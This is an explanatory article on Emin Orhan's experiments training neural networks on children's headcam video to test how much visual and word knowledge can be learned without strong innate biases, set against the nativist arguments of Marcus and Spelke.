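# Emin Orhan on what neural networks can learn from a child's experience without built-in knowledge

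## The question Orhan set out to test

Emin Orhan is a machine learning researcher and neuroscientist who trained neural networks on video from cameras that young children wore on their heads. He did most of this work at New York University with the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake. Their main claim is that a network without strong inductive biases can learn useful high-level visual representations from a sample of one child's visual experience. A representation is the set of numbers a network computes from an image. It is high-level if it captures what the image shows (a cat, a kitchen) and not only the colours and edges. An inductive bias is anything in a learner, other than its data, that makes it favour some conclusions over others. A strong one is a built-in assumption about a single domain, such as objects, agents or the meanings of words.

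The claim is part of the long dispute over nature and nurture. Infants can tell some classes of animal apart at three or four months, well before they speak, and it is often unclear where such knowledge comes from. In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) asked how much of this knowledge general learning mechanisms could extract from a child's own sensory data, and how much requires something more substantial at birth. Four years later, in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2024) concluded that broadly useful representations are "robustly learnable from a sample of a child's visual experience". Their preprint abstract (Orhan and Lake, 2023) had said "representative sample". They sensibly dropped "representative" from the published abstract, since an hour or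 two of video a week leaves out most of a child's week.

Before taking up this problem, Orhan studied human visual memory and how populations of neurons encode what a person sees. He now lists the headcam studies on his home page as earlier work. His current interests are open datasets and generative models for neuroscience, and models that identify structures in 3D microscope images. His list of papers runs to 2026.

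In 2020, Orhan and colleagues set out to measure what is "learnable in principle", and did not require the learning algorithm to be one that a brain could run. A success in the headcam experiments is therefore an existence proof. If a network with no built-in notion of objects learns to sort images by the objects in them, then the notion is not necessary for that task, at least for a learner with the network's other advantages. Children might still start life with it. Yuan's *Beyond Learnability* also takes the result to be about computational plausibility, but describes the learning as "without inherent biases". Orhan and Lake did not go that far, and every network has some inherent biases.

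### Which biases, and how specific

Any finite set of observations fits many conclusions, so a learner that favoured none of them could not generalise beyond those observations. Suppose a network is trained on images in which cups appear only in the left half. If its design assumes that an object's identity doesn't depend on its position in the image, a property called translation invariance, it can also recognise a cup on the right. This assumption is a general bias because it works equally for cups, faces and printed letters.

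Suppose a ball rolls behind a sofa. A learner that starts out assuming the world consists of bounded objects that persist when hidden will conclude that the ball is still there, even if it has never seen a hidden ball reappear. This assumption is a strong inductive bias because it applies only to physical objects. A learner without it would have to learn from experience that things that disappear behind sofas tend to reappear.

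Orhan and Lake acknowledge two general biases in the networks they trained. One is translation invariance, and the other is hierarchical composition, in which later layers build complex features from simpler ones. Most of the networks were vision transformers, which cut an image into small square patches and process them together. These transformers started with random values for the position of each patch, so apart from the division into patches, they had to learn the layout of an image from data. Orhan and Lake also trained one convolutional design, which has a further spatial bias because each of its filters covers a small neighbourhood of the image. None of these designs contains anything specific to objects, agents or places.

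Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how much more than this a child needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* (2012) roughly defines nativists as holding that important elements of our understanding of the world are innate, and empiricists as denying this and basing all knowledge in experience. Hardly anyone now holds the empiricist view in such a simple form. The philosopher Cameron Buckner points out that a mind with no structure at all would learn nothing from any amount of stimulation. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023), Buckner adds that even the behaviourists, the usual example of extreme empiricism, had to assume inborn needs, reflexes and sensory mechanisms before conditioning could begin.

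Buckner adopts a definition from the philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis that better describes the modern dispute. Empiricists think that people acquire concepts mostly through a small number of innate, general-purpose systems. Nativists, among them the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Gary Marcus, think that innate concepts or special-purpose learning systems also play a key part. Both sides accept that people have innate learning systems and acquire most of their concepts through experience. They disagree about how many innate concepts and systems there are and how specialized they are.

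Some mechanisms are more domain-specific than others. Buckner's clearest example of a domain-specific one is a prey detector that responds only to flies and controls only the darting of a tongue. He puts a memory store that can record any experience at the other extreme. The concept of an object lies between the two. It covers far more situations than the concepts of disease or kinship, which some nativists also think may be innate, so Buckner treats it as one of the more general nativist proposals. Orhan and Lake count it as strong, so their results bear on a fairly moderate nativism as well as on versions that assume more innate knowledge.

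Buckner suggests testing the dispute by building some artificial systems with innate abstract knowledge and others with only general capacities to learn, then comparing them. Orhan carried out the empiricist half of that experiment. He used networks and training methods with only general inductive biases and examined how much the networks learned.

### Video from three children

Such an experiment needs a realistic sample of what a child sees, and until recently nobody had a suitable one. Image recognition systems learned from internet photographs, which people had framed, focused and selected. Some researchers had put cameras on children, but Orhan and colleagues found these recordings unsuitable because they consisted of short segments from many children. Combining video from many homes gives a network more variety than any one child sees. If all the video comes from a single child, the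 network learns from only part of what that child experienced. The existing long first-person recordings of one individual came from a graduate student, not a child.

*SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) supplied the missing data. Three families, two in the United States and one in Australia, recorded their children over periods of up to two years. Orhan and Lake used 194 hours from child S (aged 6 to 30 months), 141 hours from child A (8 to 31 months) and 137 hours from child Y (7 to 24 months), 472 hours in all. At five frames a second, that yields about nine million images. Orhan and colleagues had counted 221 hours for S in 2020, so some papers put the total near 500 hours.

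Each child wore a small camera with a fisheye lens near the centre of the forehead. The families filmed ordinary life in and around homes, cars and neighbourhoods. They aimed for two sessions a week, one at a fixed time and one at a random time, but most of Y's sessions fall between seven and ten in the morning. They let the camera run until the battery died or 90 minutes had passed. When a child refused to wear the camera, a parent set it down nearby, so some of the footage is not first-person. All three children had mothers who were psychologists, and none had siblings during the recording period.

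The sample is also small. Assuming twelve hours of sleep a day, Orhan and Lake estimate that the video from all three children amounts to about 40 days of visual experience, roughly a hundredth of a developmentally realistic amount. The BabyView Project has since assembled a larger open collection, with higher resolution and more diverse families, but Orhan's experiments with children's video use SAYCam.

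### Learning without labels

Researchers had also lacked a powerful way for networks to learn from raw video. The image recognition networks of the 2010s learned mostly from labelled photographs, but children aren't given labels for everything they see. Self-supervised learning needs no labels because it takes its learning signal from the data itself. The program hides or alters part of an image and gives the network a task whose answer can be found in the original. It then measures the network's error and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the error slightly smaller. After many millions of such steps, researchers no longer need the task. They keep the network and the features it now computes from any image.

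In DINO, a method from Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, the task is to match altered copies of the same image. The program crops the image in different ways and changes its colours or blurs it. One copy goes to a network called the student and another to a network called the teacher, which has the same design but different weights. Each turns its copy into a probability distribution over a fixed number of outputs, to which nobody has assigned any meaning. Training reduces the mismatch between the two distributions, measured by the cross-entropy

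H(P_t, P_s) = −Σᵢ P_t(i) log P_s(i),

where P_t is the teacher's distribution for one copy and P_s the student's for the other. The error changes only the student's weights directly. The teacher's weights θ_t follow as a slow running average of the student's weights θ_s:

θ_t ← λθ_t + (1 − λ)θ_s,

with λ rising from 0.996 to 1 over the course of training. The teacher receives only large crops, whereas the student also receives small ones, so the student has to produce from an ear or a paw roughly what the teacher produces from most of the cat.

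The two networks could match perfectly by giving the same output for every image, without learning anything. Caron and colleagues prevent this with two adjustments to the teacher's output. Centring keeps any one dimension from dominating, and sharpening keeps the distribution from becoming uniform.

DINO has an inductive bias of its own, although a general one. It rewards a match between a frame and a recoloured crop of it, which builds in the assumption that colour and framing matter little to what an image shows. Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, applied DINO to video by treating the frames as independent images, so the method makes no explicit use of how things move from one frame to the next.

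Masked autoencoders learn by predicting the missing parts of their input. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) divide an image into patches and hide 75% of them at random. The main network, the encoder, processes only the visible patches. A much smaller decoder uses the encoder's output and placeholders for the gaps to predict the pixel values of the hidden patches. The error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true pixels in those patches. After training, the researchers discard the decoder. The high proportion of hidden patches matters because a network can fill a single gap by extending the lines and textures around it, but predicting three quarters of an image requires some understanding of the whole object or scene.

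This method has practical advantages for work on children's experience. Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, chose it for experiments on what he calls human-like video, meaning long, continuous, mostly first-person footage resembling what a person sees. Masked autoencoders need no alteration of the images beyond random cropping, so the training data stay closer to what a person sees than they would with heavy recolouring and blurring. Because the encoder skips the hidden patches, a university researcher with a modest budget can also train much larger networks.

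### ImageNet and the two tests

Training of this kind produces features that are not connected to category names. To test whether the features distinguish a cup from a shoe, researchers have to make that connection using labelled images. They usually use ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories and another 50,000 photographs for measuring accuracy. They report either top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first choice of category is right, or top-5 accuracy, the share for which the right category is among its first five choices.

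In a linear probe, the experimenter freezes the trained network and trains only a single-layer classifier on top of it. The classifier scores each category with a weighted sum of the network's features. Because the classifier is so simple, high accuracy means that the features already separate the categories fairly directly. However, the classifier normally learns from the entire labelled training set, and Orhan doubted that the procedure has any clear human counterpart.

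Few-shot fine-tuning uses far fewer labels but adjusts the whole network. Orhan modelled it on an experiment in which human annotators could consult 13 labelled photographs for each ImageNet category. He fine-tuned his networks on the same number per category, a total of 13,000 photographs, or about 1% of the training set. He also ran a version with 2% to partly account for the fact that people have usually seen many of the categories before the experiment.

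The choice of test can change how well the same network appears to perform. In 2021 Orhan extrapolated how much human-like video a DINO-trained network would need to reach human-level accuracy on ImageNet. His estimate was about a thousand years with a linear probe, 2.3 million years with fine-tuning on 2% of the labels, and 1.4 billion years with fine-tuning on 1%. Much of that gap is probably due to the number of labels, since the probe used roughly a hundred times as many as the 1% fine-tuning. When both tests use all the labels, fine-tuning does better. Kaiming He and colleagues got 73.5% top-1 accuracy from a masked autoencoder with a linear probe and 84.9% by fine-tuning the whole network.

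Linear probes and fine-tuning also rank training methods differently. Kaiming He and colleagues compared masked autoencoders with MoCo v3, which did better on the linear probe but worse once they fine-tuned even one block of layers. Masked autoencoders seem to form useful features that are hard to extract with a weighted sum. Orhan and Lake kept their networks frozen during testing and found that DINO did better than masked autoencoders. Orhan used masked autoencoders and few-shot fine-tuning for his 2023 estimates, so scores from the two papers cannot be compared directly.

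## What Orhan's networks learned from children's headcam video

For their first experiments, in 2020, Orhan and colleagues devised a training task called temporal classification. The program cuts all of one child's video into episodes of equal length and numbers them. The network gets a single frame and has to pick the episode it came from. Episodes of 288 seconds worked best. At that length, S's 221 hours of video make about 2,800 episodes.

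The task is useful because some things in a scene change faster than others. During five minutes in a kitchen, the child's angle of view keeps changing and people's hands keep moving, but the kitchen and most of the objects in it stay the same. To give the same answer for all those frames, a network has to ignore the fast changes and rely on what stays constant, which is often something people have a word for.

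Orhan and colleagues trained a separate small convolutional network on each child's video, froze it and tested it with linear probes. On ImageNet, top-1 accuracy was 20.9% for the network trained on S's video, 18.1% for A's and 17.6% for Y's. An untrained network of the same design got 1.2%. A method that treats the frames as unrelated images reached 16.4% with S's video, so the timing of the frames helped.

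About 21% is low, but ImageNet is a hard test for a network that has seen little beyond one family's surroundings. Two other tests were closer to what a child sees. One used 58,000 frames from S's video, which the researchers sorted into 26 categories such as cat, door and computer. The other used videos of toys and household objects being turned and moved. The networks did well on both and sometimes beat a network trained on ImageNet. The networks trained on A's or Y's video could also sort the frames from S's video, so they had learned more than what particular rooms look like.

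### Nine tests of one child's video

The 2024 study was much larger. Orhan and Lake trained vision transformers in three sizes, with about 21 million, 85 million and 306 million weights, and a convolutional network with 25 million. They used DINO, masked autoencoders and Mugs, which combines DINO's matching task with one that pushes the features of different images apart. They trained networks on each child's video alone and on all three children's video together. DINO gave the best results. Design made little difference, except that the smallest transformer did worse. The scores below come from a mid-sized transformer trained with DINO.

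Seven of the nine tests were classification tasks, using frames from S's video, everyday objects on a white background, objects filmed against changing backgrounds, ImageNet photographs, distorted versions of those photographs, a second photograph collection limited to common categories, and pictures of places. The other two tested whether the network's features captured where things were. One task was to label every pixel of a photograph with a category. The other was to outline an object in the later frames of a clip, given its outline in the first. This last test involved no further training, while the other eight used linear probes.

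Orhan and Lake divided each score by the score the same transformer got when trained on all of ImageNet, then averaged the nine results. For comparison, they trained the transformer on a tenth of ImageNet, on 200 hours of short YouTube clips from Kinetics-700, and on 200 hours of adults' headcam video from Ego4D.

| Training data | Average relative score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100% | – |
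| YouTube clips, 200 hours | 74.5% | 6.7 |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70.2% | 8.0 |
| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7% | 8.4 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7% | 6.0 |
| Child A, 141 hours | 66.5% | 7.1 |
| Adult headcams, 200 hours | 65.6% | 7.1 |
| Child Y, 137 hours | 64.5% | 7.2 |
| None (untrained network) | 18.6% | 5.7 |

A relative score of 70% means that, averaged over the tests, the network did 70% as well as one trained on 1.28 million clear photographs, not that it classified 70% of images correctly. The standard errors are large because they measure how much the score varied from test to test.

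The results were similar for all three children, although their homes and habits differed. This is probably the strongest evidence that the finding doesn't depend on something peculiar to one family. S's video contains about 3.5 million frames but helped the network only about as much as 128,000 photographs, a tenth of ImageNet. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so most of them add little. Adding the other two children's video to S's more than doubled the footage but raised the score by only half a point.

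### Categories, locations and missing legs

The networks also grouped images in ways that nobody had trained them to. Orhan and Lake took the network trained on S, averaged its features over the test photographs in each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and plotted the averages so that similar ones lay close together. Dog categories tended to lie near each other, and birds, vehicles, food and musical instruments formed clusters of their own. The researchers used the labels only to compute the averages and colour the plot. In an untrained network, the clusters were weak or absent. When the researchers looked up the images that the trained network represented as most similar to a given photograph, even the mistakes often made sense, such as matching a bird with horses or dogs.

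The features also contained information about where things were. After training a classifier to recognise categories in S's frames, Orhan and Lake mapped which parts of an image contributed most to the classification. For a basket, a car or a foot, the maps often highlighted roughly the right area, though no one had marked any locations during training. The maps missed some small objects and often spread onto neighbouring surfaces.

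This spread reflects the networks' main weakness, which is that they responded more to backgrounds and contours, and less to the object itself, than the network trained on all of ImageNet. One of the nine tests measures this directly, using 50 objects filmed against the same 11 backgrounds. The classifier is trained on six backgrounds and tested on the other five. A network that relied on the background would score about 2%, which is chance. The children's networks did worse on this test than the ImageNet network. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet also focused less on objects, so Orhan and Lake suggest that a network may need to see objects against many different backgrounds before it separates object from background.

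They found a similar weakness in generative networks, which produce images. These networks first learned to encode each frame as a grid of numbers from a fixed list, then to predict each number from the ones before it, as a language model predicts the next word. Given the top half of a picture, the network trained on S could usually continue an object's colour, texture and rough outline, but it was poor at detail and couldn't give a dog plausible legs. A network trained on ImageNet did much better.

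Orhan and Lake conclude from these results that two of the strong biases psychologists have proposed may be unnecessary: an innate ability to separate objects from their surroundings, and a taxonomic bias, which is the tendency to group things by kind, so that a dog goes with other dogs and not with its bone. Their evidence is better for the second, because the clusters appeared without labels, while the networks separated objects from backgrounds only roughly. Orhan and Lake leave open whether more video would fix this or whether a network needs a built-in bias towards objects.

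### Actions

The 2024 networks above all learned from still frames. Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, extended the masked autoencoder to clips of 16 frames, about four seconds long, and hid 90% of each clip. They then fine-tuned the network on 10 or 50 labelled clips per action. The network trained on S's video did about as well as one trained on 200 hours of YouTube clips. On a test in which people perform the same action with many different objects, it did far better than a network trained on S's video as still images, so it must have used movement. Most children say the verbs for ten of the test's actions by 30 months. With 50 examples per action, the network's top-5 accuracy was 56% on these ten and 64% on the others. It did best on narrowly defined actions such as turning the camera left while filming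 (97%), which one would not expect of a toddler. Learning from movement also improved object recognition. After fine-tuning on 2% of ImageNet's labels, the video network reached 69%, against 57% for the network trained on the same footage as still images. The gain was especially large on sketches and stylised pictures, which suggests that the video network relied more on shape and less on texture.

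### Words

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, replaced category labels with something a child actually receives, the speech of the people around it. Orhan was one of the four authors. They used 61 hours of S's recordings, which gave them 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. One network turned a frame into a list of numbers v, and another turned an utterance into a list u of the same length. Training made the two lists similar when the frame and the utterance occurred together and dissimilar when they didn't. For a batch of N pairs, the error for matching frames to utterances is

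L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(vᵢ·uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ/τ) ],

where τ is a constant that controls how heavily the closest wrong matches count. A second term does the same for matching utterances to frames, and the program minimises the average of the two. Nothing in this procedure is specific to language.

The test gave the network a word and four pictures to choose from. On 22 concepts from S's own video, it chose correctly 61.6% of the time, where chance is 25%. When Vong and colleagues shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, accuracy fell to 26.7%. With an untrained vision network it was 38.0%. CLIP, a network of the same general type trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, got 66.7%. The test frames are cluttered and some of the categories are ambiguous, so this small gap understates the difference between the two networks. On clean pictures of 64 kinds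 of object, CLIP got 99.4% and the network trained on S got 34.7%. The network trained on S had learned to connect many words to the things S usually saw when hearing them, but it recognised unfamiliar examples much less reliably.

It also did badly on "hand", a word that infants usually learn early. Vong told the journalist Elizabeth Gibney that babies have a lot of experience with their own hands, and that the model lacks this.

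In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) tested whether the result would hold for other children, using speech recognition software to transcribe the recordings of all three. On a new test with 41 categories, the networks got 51% for S, 49% for Y and 43% for A. Vong and Lake suspect that A's result was lower because her parents often talked to each other about things that weren't in view. They also trained a network on videos of S that did not overlap with the test videos, and it still got 57.1% on the original 22 concepts. In the journal version, Vong and Lake (2026) add that S was diagnosed with autism at the age of three, after the recordings ended. They cite earlier research that found only limited differences between what caregivers say to autistic toddlers and to other toddlers. The results for A and Y matter more here because they show that the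 finding does not depend on S alone.

The most direct published criticism is that the original network cycled through the shuffled recordings up to 400 times, whereas a child lives through each day once and in order. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2025 that such differences undermine any conclusions about children. In reply, the team, which included Lake, fed S's recordings to a network once, in chronological order. With the original training method, accuracy fell to 27.5%, barely above chance. With a method that groups the video into events and trains repeatedly on stored examples, it rose to 43.4%, compared with 57.3% for repeated, shuffled training.

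This answers Bowers only in part. The network's memory could hold the equivalent of 60% of the video, so it saw much of it several times. When Jiang and colleagues cut the memory to 12%, the best accuracy dropped from 45.0% to 38.5%, about one percentage point above that of a simpler method of replaying old examples. Some word learning is possible from a single chronological pass, but most of the reported accuracy depends on revisiting the recordings.

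Other researchers have responded by adding a bias towards objects. *Objects Before Words* (2026) points out that the original method pairs each utterance with a single frame, which may not show the thing being talked about. It proposes following candidate objects through a short stretch of video and matching the speech to those objects. Such a built-in bias could make learning more efficient, even though Vong and colleagues showed that a network can learn some words without it.

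### What else went into the experiments

The phrase "without strong inductive biases" describes the networks' design, but human knowledge or a child's innate tendencies could have entered the experiments in other ways.

The effect of the design is the easiest to check. An untrained transformer has the same layered structure and translation invariance as a trained one, and it scored 18.6%, so most of the performance of the children's networks came from training. The design surely also made the training more effective to some extent, but the convolutional network, which has an extra spatial bias, did no better than transformers that had to learn the layout of an image from scratch.

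The image alterations are harder to dismiss. DINO's designers, who made it match recoloured copies of an image, already knew that a red cup and a blue cup are both cups, so their knowledge shaped what the network learned to ignore. In 2020, Orhan and colleagues called such alterations "unrealistic", although they also found that leaving them out lowered accuracy only slightly. Yuan defends them as a stand-in for the varied views a child gets by moving around and handling things. Orhan and Lake similarly compare cropping to the way the eye sees only a small area sharply. Yuan's defence fits cropping well, but it fits less well when DINO turns a picture grey or inverts its bright tones. The best reply is that the video network still learned useful features when its training used only cropping and mirror images.

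Orhan and colleagues used labels to test the networks. A linear probe on ImageNet uses over a million, far more than any child hears. But the untrained network did badly with the same labels, which suggests that labels alone don't explain the trained networks' accuracy. The clusters of categories are also evidence that much of the structure was there before any classifier was trained. In the 2020 study, labels also influenced the training method, because Orhan and colleagues chose the episode length and frame rate that gave the best classification accuracy. In the video study, Orhan and colleagues concede that even fine-tuning on a few dozen labels per category may not be psychologically realistic, and recommend training on speech and images together.

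The last objection is that the child has already partly structured the video by deciding where to look, what to pick up and how long to hold it. If infants have an innate interest in faces or in objects that move on their own, the headcam video reflects that interest, and a network trained on it benefits without having the interest built in. Orhan and Lake accept that their results are about what can be learned from video that the child has partly structured.

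Their comparisons suggest that this structure wasn't essential for the skills they tested. The network trained on adults' headcam video did about as well as those trained on A and Y, and the one trained on YouTube clips did better than all of the children's networks. But adults also choose where to look, and people choose what to film. Orhan and Lake add that their tests are broad and could miss finer differences. Settling the question would require video from a camera whose movements did not depend on a person's interests.

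### Too generous or too harsh

Orhan and Lake list several other differences between their networks and children, some of which favor the networks. The networks learned by gradient descent, which adjusts every weight according to its exact effect on the error, and brains probably can't do this across many layers. If biological learning is less powerful, children may need more innate help than the networks did. The image alterations also effectively gave the networks more data, and it is unclear whether anything similar happens in people.

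Most of the other differences between the networks and a child make the results underestimate what can be learned from a child's experience. The networks had only weeks of visual experience, from a camera with much lower resolution than the eye and a lot of motion blur. They had no touch or sound, although the word-learning network received transcripts of speech. They also couldn't act. A child who wonders what the back of a toy looks like can turn it over, and Orhan and his coauthors think a network that could do the same might learn more from the same amount of experience.

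More data and more senses would very likely improve the networks, but nobody has measured most of these effects, so we can't say which side outweighs the other.

Two psychologists published commentaries on the 2024 study. One was Justin Wood, who raises newborn chicks in enclosures where he controls everything they see, and trains AI models on the same visual data. Wood (2024), in *Artificial intelligence tackles the nature–nurture debate*, reads the study as showing that visual knowledge can be learned without innate biases about objects or space. According to the podcast Brain Inspired, where he described his work, he does not treat the nature–nurture debate as a choice between two sides.

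The other was Lei Yuan of the University of Colorado Boulder, who is more interested in how the networks learned. Some recent theories hold that children learn categories largely by hearing the names of things. Yuan takes the study as evidence that a learner can learn a lot about categories from visual similarity alone. She also suggests that the networks' attention to whole scenes and poor grasp of detail may tell us something about infants, whose vision is blurry at first. Blurred vision might help them notice the overall shapes that different views of an object have in common. The idea is attractive, but the networks trained on small parts of ImageNet are evidence against it. They learned from sharp photographs and were also less focused on objects, so too little variety in the training images may be enough to explain the weaker focus.

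## The case for innate structure, and how far Orhan's results answer it

Gary Marcus, one of the psychologists Buckner counts as nativists, thinks AI researchers expect learning to do too much. He argued this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), two years before Orhan's first headcam study. He criticized the game-playing programs of the AI company DeepMind and the views of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, but most of his arguments also apply to the headcam networks.

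Marcus treats cognition as a function of four variables:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e).

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats for representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no innate knowledge or formats and only a minimal algorithm, such as a rule for adjusting weights. DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered Go by playing against itself, as "starting *tabula rasa*". Marcus points out that its programmers built in the rules of Go, the layout of the board and its symmetries. They also gave it convolutional layers, which recognise a pattern wherever it occurs on the board, and a tree search, which works through possible moves and replies. An earlier DeepMind program for Atari video games had much less built in. Marcus suspects it would have failed at Go, and infers that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength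 to its extra built-in structure.

Marcus thinks AI needs more innate structure and lists ten candidates, drawn from his own work and Elizabeth Spelke's, including representations of objects, causality, operations over variables, and the distinction between a kind of thing and its individual members. At a debate in 2017, LeCun said that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus admits that his positive argument is the weaker half of his case. AlphaGo Zero suggests that the right structure helps with board games, but as far as he knew, nobody had searched systematically for structure that helps with many kinds of problem.

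Marcus's list also includes translation invariance, which is built into the convolutional networks that Orhan and his colleagues trained alongside other kinds. The 2020 training task, which rewards a network for giving the same answer for frames a few minutes apart, arguably relies on another item on the list, spatiotemporal contiguity. So the two positions differ mainly over the more specific items, such as objects and causality.

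Marcus also rejects the idea that nativists play down learning. In *5 myths about learning and innateness* (2022), he argues that a learner needs at least one learning mechanism that it didn't learn, so everyone who believes in learning is a nativist of some kind. He counts anyone who thinks something non-trivial is innate as a nativist, even if it isn't knowledge about a particular domain. No experiment with neural networks could count against nativism in this sense, because every network starts with a learning rule. Marcus's own guess, that people have many innate mechanisms, some of them domain-specific, is easier to test. One of his arguments is that a chimpanzee raised among humans doesn't develop a human mind. This is good evidence that experience isn't enough, but chimpanzees might lack a general learning ability rather than one specific to language.

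Marcus makes three claims that need different evidence. He argues that many problems are out of reach for a system without the right built-in structure, that AI systems need far more data than children, and that children have innate knowledge. A network trained on headcam video can refute the claim about what is out of reach, but only for the abilities it acquires. It bears on the claim about data because it learns from a sample of what one child saw, although Orhan's networks fell well short of human performance. The experiments can't show what children are born with, because they tested only networks.

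### Rules that extend to new items

An operation over variables is a rule that works the same way whatever item it is applied to. For example, "x twice" means doing x and then doing x again. Someone who can follow "walk twice" and "look twice", and who then learns what "jump" means, can follow "jump twice" on first hearing it by putting "jump" in place of x. A system that has only learned which actions go with which phrases has no basis for an answer, because it has never encountered that phrase. Marcus thinks people can do this because they have innate machinery for it, and cites his team's finding that infants picked up abstract rules from two minutes of an artificial language.

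SCAN, a test that Brenden Lake designed with Marco Baroni, measures this ability in networks. The network must translate commands such as "turn left twice" into sequences of actions. In one version, "jump" appears only on its own during training but in combinations during testing. Another version tests the network on longer sequences than those it trained on. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) compared networks that learned only from SCAN's examples with networks of the same design that had first trained on other data.

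| Network size and earlier training | "Jump" in new combinations | Longer sequences | Average of seven versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million weights, none | 0.0% | 7.5% | 43.3% |
| 220 million, mostly English web text | 93.6% | 13.5% | 65.2% |
| 220 million, mostly computer code | 5.2% | 5.0% | 66.4% |
| 220 million, protein sequences | 0.0% | 11.6% | 32.5% |
| 3 billion, none | 0.0% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
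| 3 billion, mostly English web text | 96.1% | 8.3% | 76.3% |

The network improved from 0% to 93.6% without anyone adding variables or rules to its design. Knowing English doesn't fully explain the gain, because a smaller network that had learned to translate German into French improved from 2.9% to 62.7% on the same version of the task. Training on protein sequences mostly made performance worse, so the earlier data had to resemble the task in some way.

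These results refute the claim that a network without built-in operations over variables can't extend a rule to a new word. But none of the networks Orhan tested scored more than 15% on longer sequences, so the results don't show that the networks had fully acquired the rule. Language models have since improved enough to write long computer programs and prove new theorems, which constantly requires applying rules to unfamiliar items. Some of these systems also use search or proof-checking software, which makes them much closer to what Marcus recommends than a network alone.

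None of this counts against Orhan's claim about data. Models in 2021 already trained on far more language than any child hears, and today's models train on much more. Orhan also mentions research in which small, general changes to a transformer's design greatly improved its use of rules without earlier training. So huge amounts of data may not be the only alternative to built-in rules.

### Core knowledge and spatial relations

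Spelke proposes that children have innate systems of "core knowledge". In an email that Marcus quotes, she lists at least six, which deal with: objects and their motions, agents and their intentions, social beings and their engagement with others, approximate number, the geometry used for navigation, and the geometry used for recognising things by shape. She doubts there are many more, because an infant with too many systems would struggle to work out which one to use.

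The headcam tests of 2024 mostly test the last of these, recognising things by shape. Sorting clips of people pouring and folding comes closer to testing the system for agents, but a network can do that without representing what the people want. Orhan and Lake did not test number. Marcus had similarly warned, when discussing DeepMind, that a small set of built-in machinery that is enough for one category of tasks may not be enough for others.

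Much of the evidence for core knowledge comes from infants looking longer at events that seem impossible, such as an object vanishing. *Researchers trained an AI model to 'think' like a baby*, a 2022 opinion piece from Western Sydney University, describes how Piloto and colleagues used such events to compare two deep-learning models. One started as a blank slate, and the other represented the world as separate objects. The blank slate did well, but the object-based model did significantly better and needed only the equivalent of 28 hours of video. This supports Marcus's view that representations of objects make learning more efficient. But it doesn't show that they are necessary, since a better general method or more video might have closed the gap.

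In *Spatial relation categorization in infants and deep neural networks*, Davidson, Orhan and Lake (2024) tested networks on a version of another looking-time experiment. Psychologists show infants several pictures of, say, a dot above a bar, and then two new pictures, one with the dot in a different place above the bar and one with the dot below it. Infants who look longer at the picture with the dot below the bar have apparently noticed that the relation changed. Infants can do this with above and below by three or four months, and with between and outside by six or seven.

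Davidson and colleagues couldn't test networks for boredom, so they measured how similar a network's features were for different pictures. A trial counted as correct if the features were more similar for the two pictures showing the same relation than for the two showing different relations. Untrained networks scored 47% to 58%, where chance is 50%. Two networks trained on child S's video with the 2020 method scored at least 99% on above versus below and 91% to 93% on between versus outside. Neither was trained on spatial relations, and both did worse on the relation that infants learn later. They also did better on these tests than networks trained on ImageNet.

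The networks no longer matched infants when Davidson and colleagues turned the pictures sideways. Infants tell left from right at about the same age as above from below, but most of the networks did so at chance or worse. The cause was a standard training step that flips some images horizontally. This step assumes that a mirror image shows the same thing, which seems harmless for recognising cups but removes the distinction between left and right. Without the flipping, a network did only slightly worse on left and right than on above and below.

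Containment was harder for the networks. Six-month-olds who have watched someone put an object into a container treat a new view of that arrangement as familiar, and are more surprised to see the object behind the container. Most of the networks did the reverse, representing the picture of the object behind the container as more similar to the original, because about as much of the object was hidden in both. A linear classifier could still extract containment from the features, but containment had less influence on similarity than how much of the object was visible.

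This is a real difference from infants, but it isn't clear that an innate idea of containment explains it. The infants watched videos of a hand moving the object, while the networks got still pictures. But the networks also had an advantage, since most of S's video was recorded when S was much older than the infants in these experiments.

### Chicks in virtual worlds

A six-month-old has already seen a great many objects, so what it knows may not be innate. Researchers can't control everything a baby sees from birth, but Justin Wood does this with newborn chicks. His laboratory hatches them in darkness and raises them in chambers where the only objects they see are on screens. Chicks can walk on their first day. They imprint on the first object they see and try to stay near it, so a chick's position in the chamber shows where it expects the object to be.

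Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, used this method to test whether chicks expect a hidden object to go on existing. Eight chicks spent four days with a single moving object and nothing that could hide it. Then the object moved behind one of two virtual screens. During the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the screen that hid it. In a harder version, one screen slid in front of the object and carried it, hidden, to the side. Seven of the eight chose correctly.

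In the second experiment, four chicks grew up in a world where an object that went behind one screen always reappeared from behind the other. They saw this thousands of times, and the rule was as predictable as the natural one, in which the object reappears from behind the same screen. All four still went to the screen where the object had disappeared, as did four chicks raised in a natural world.

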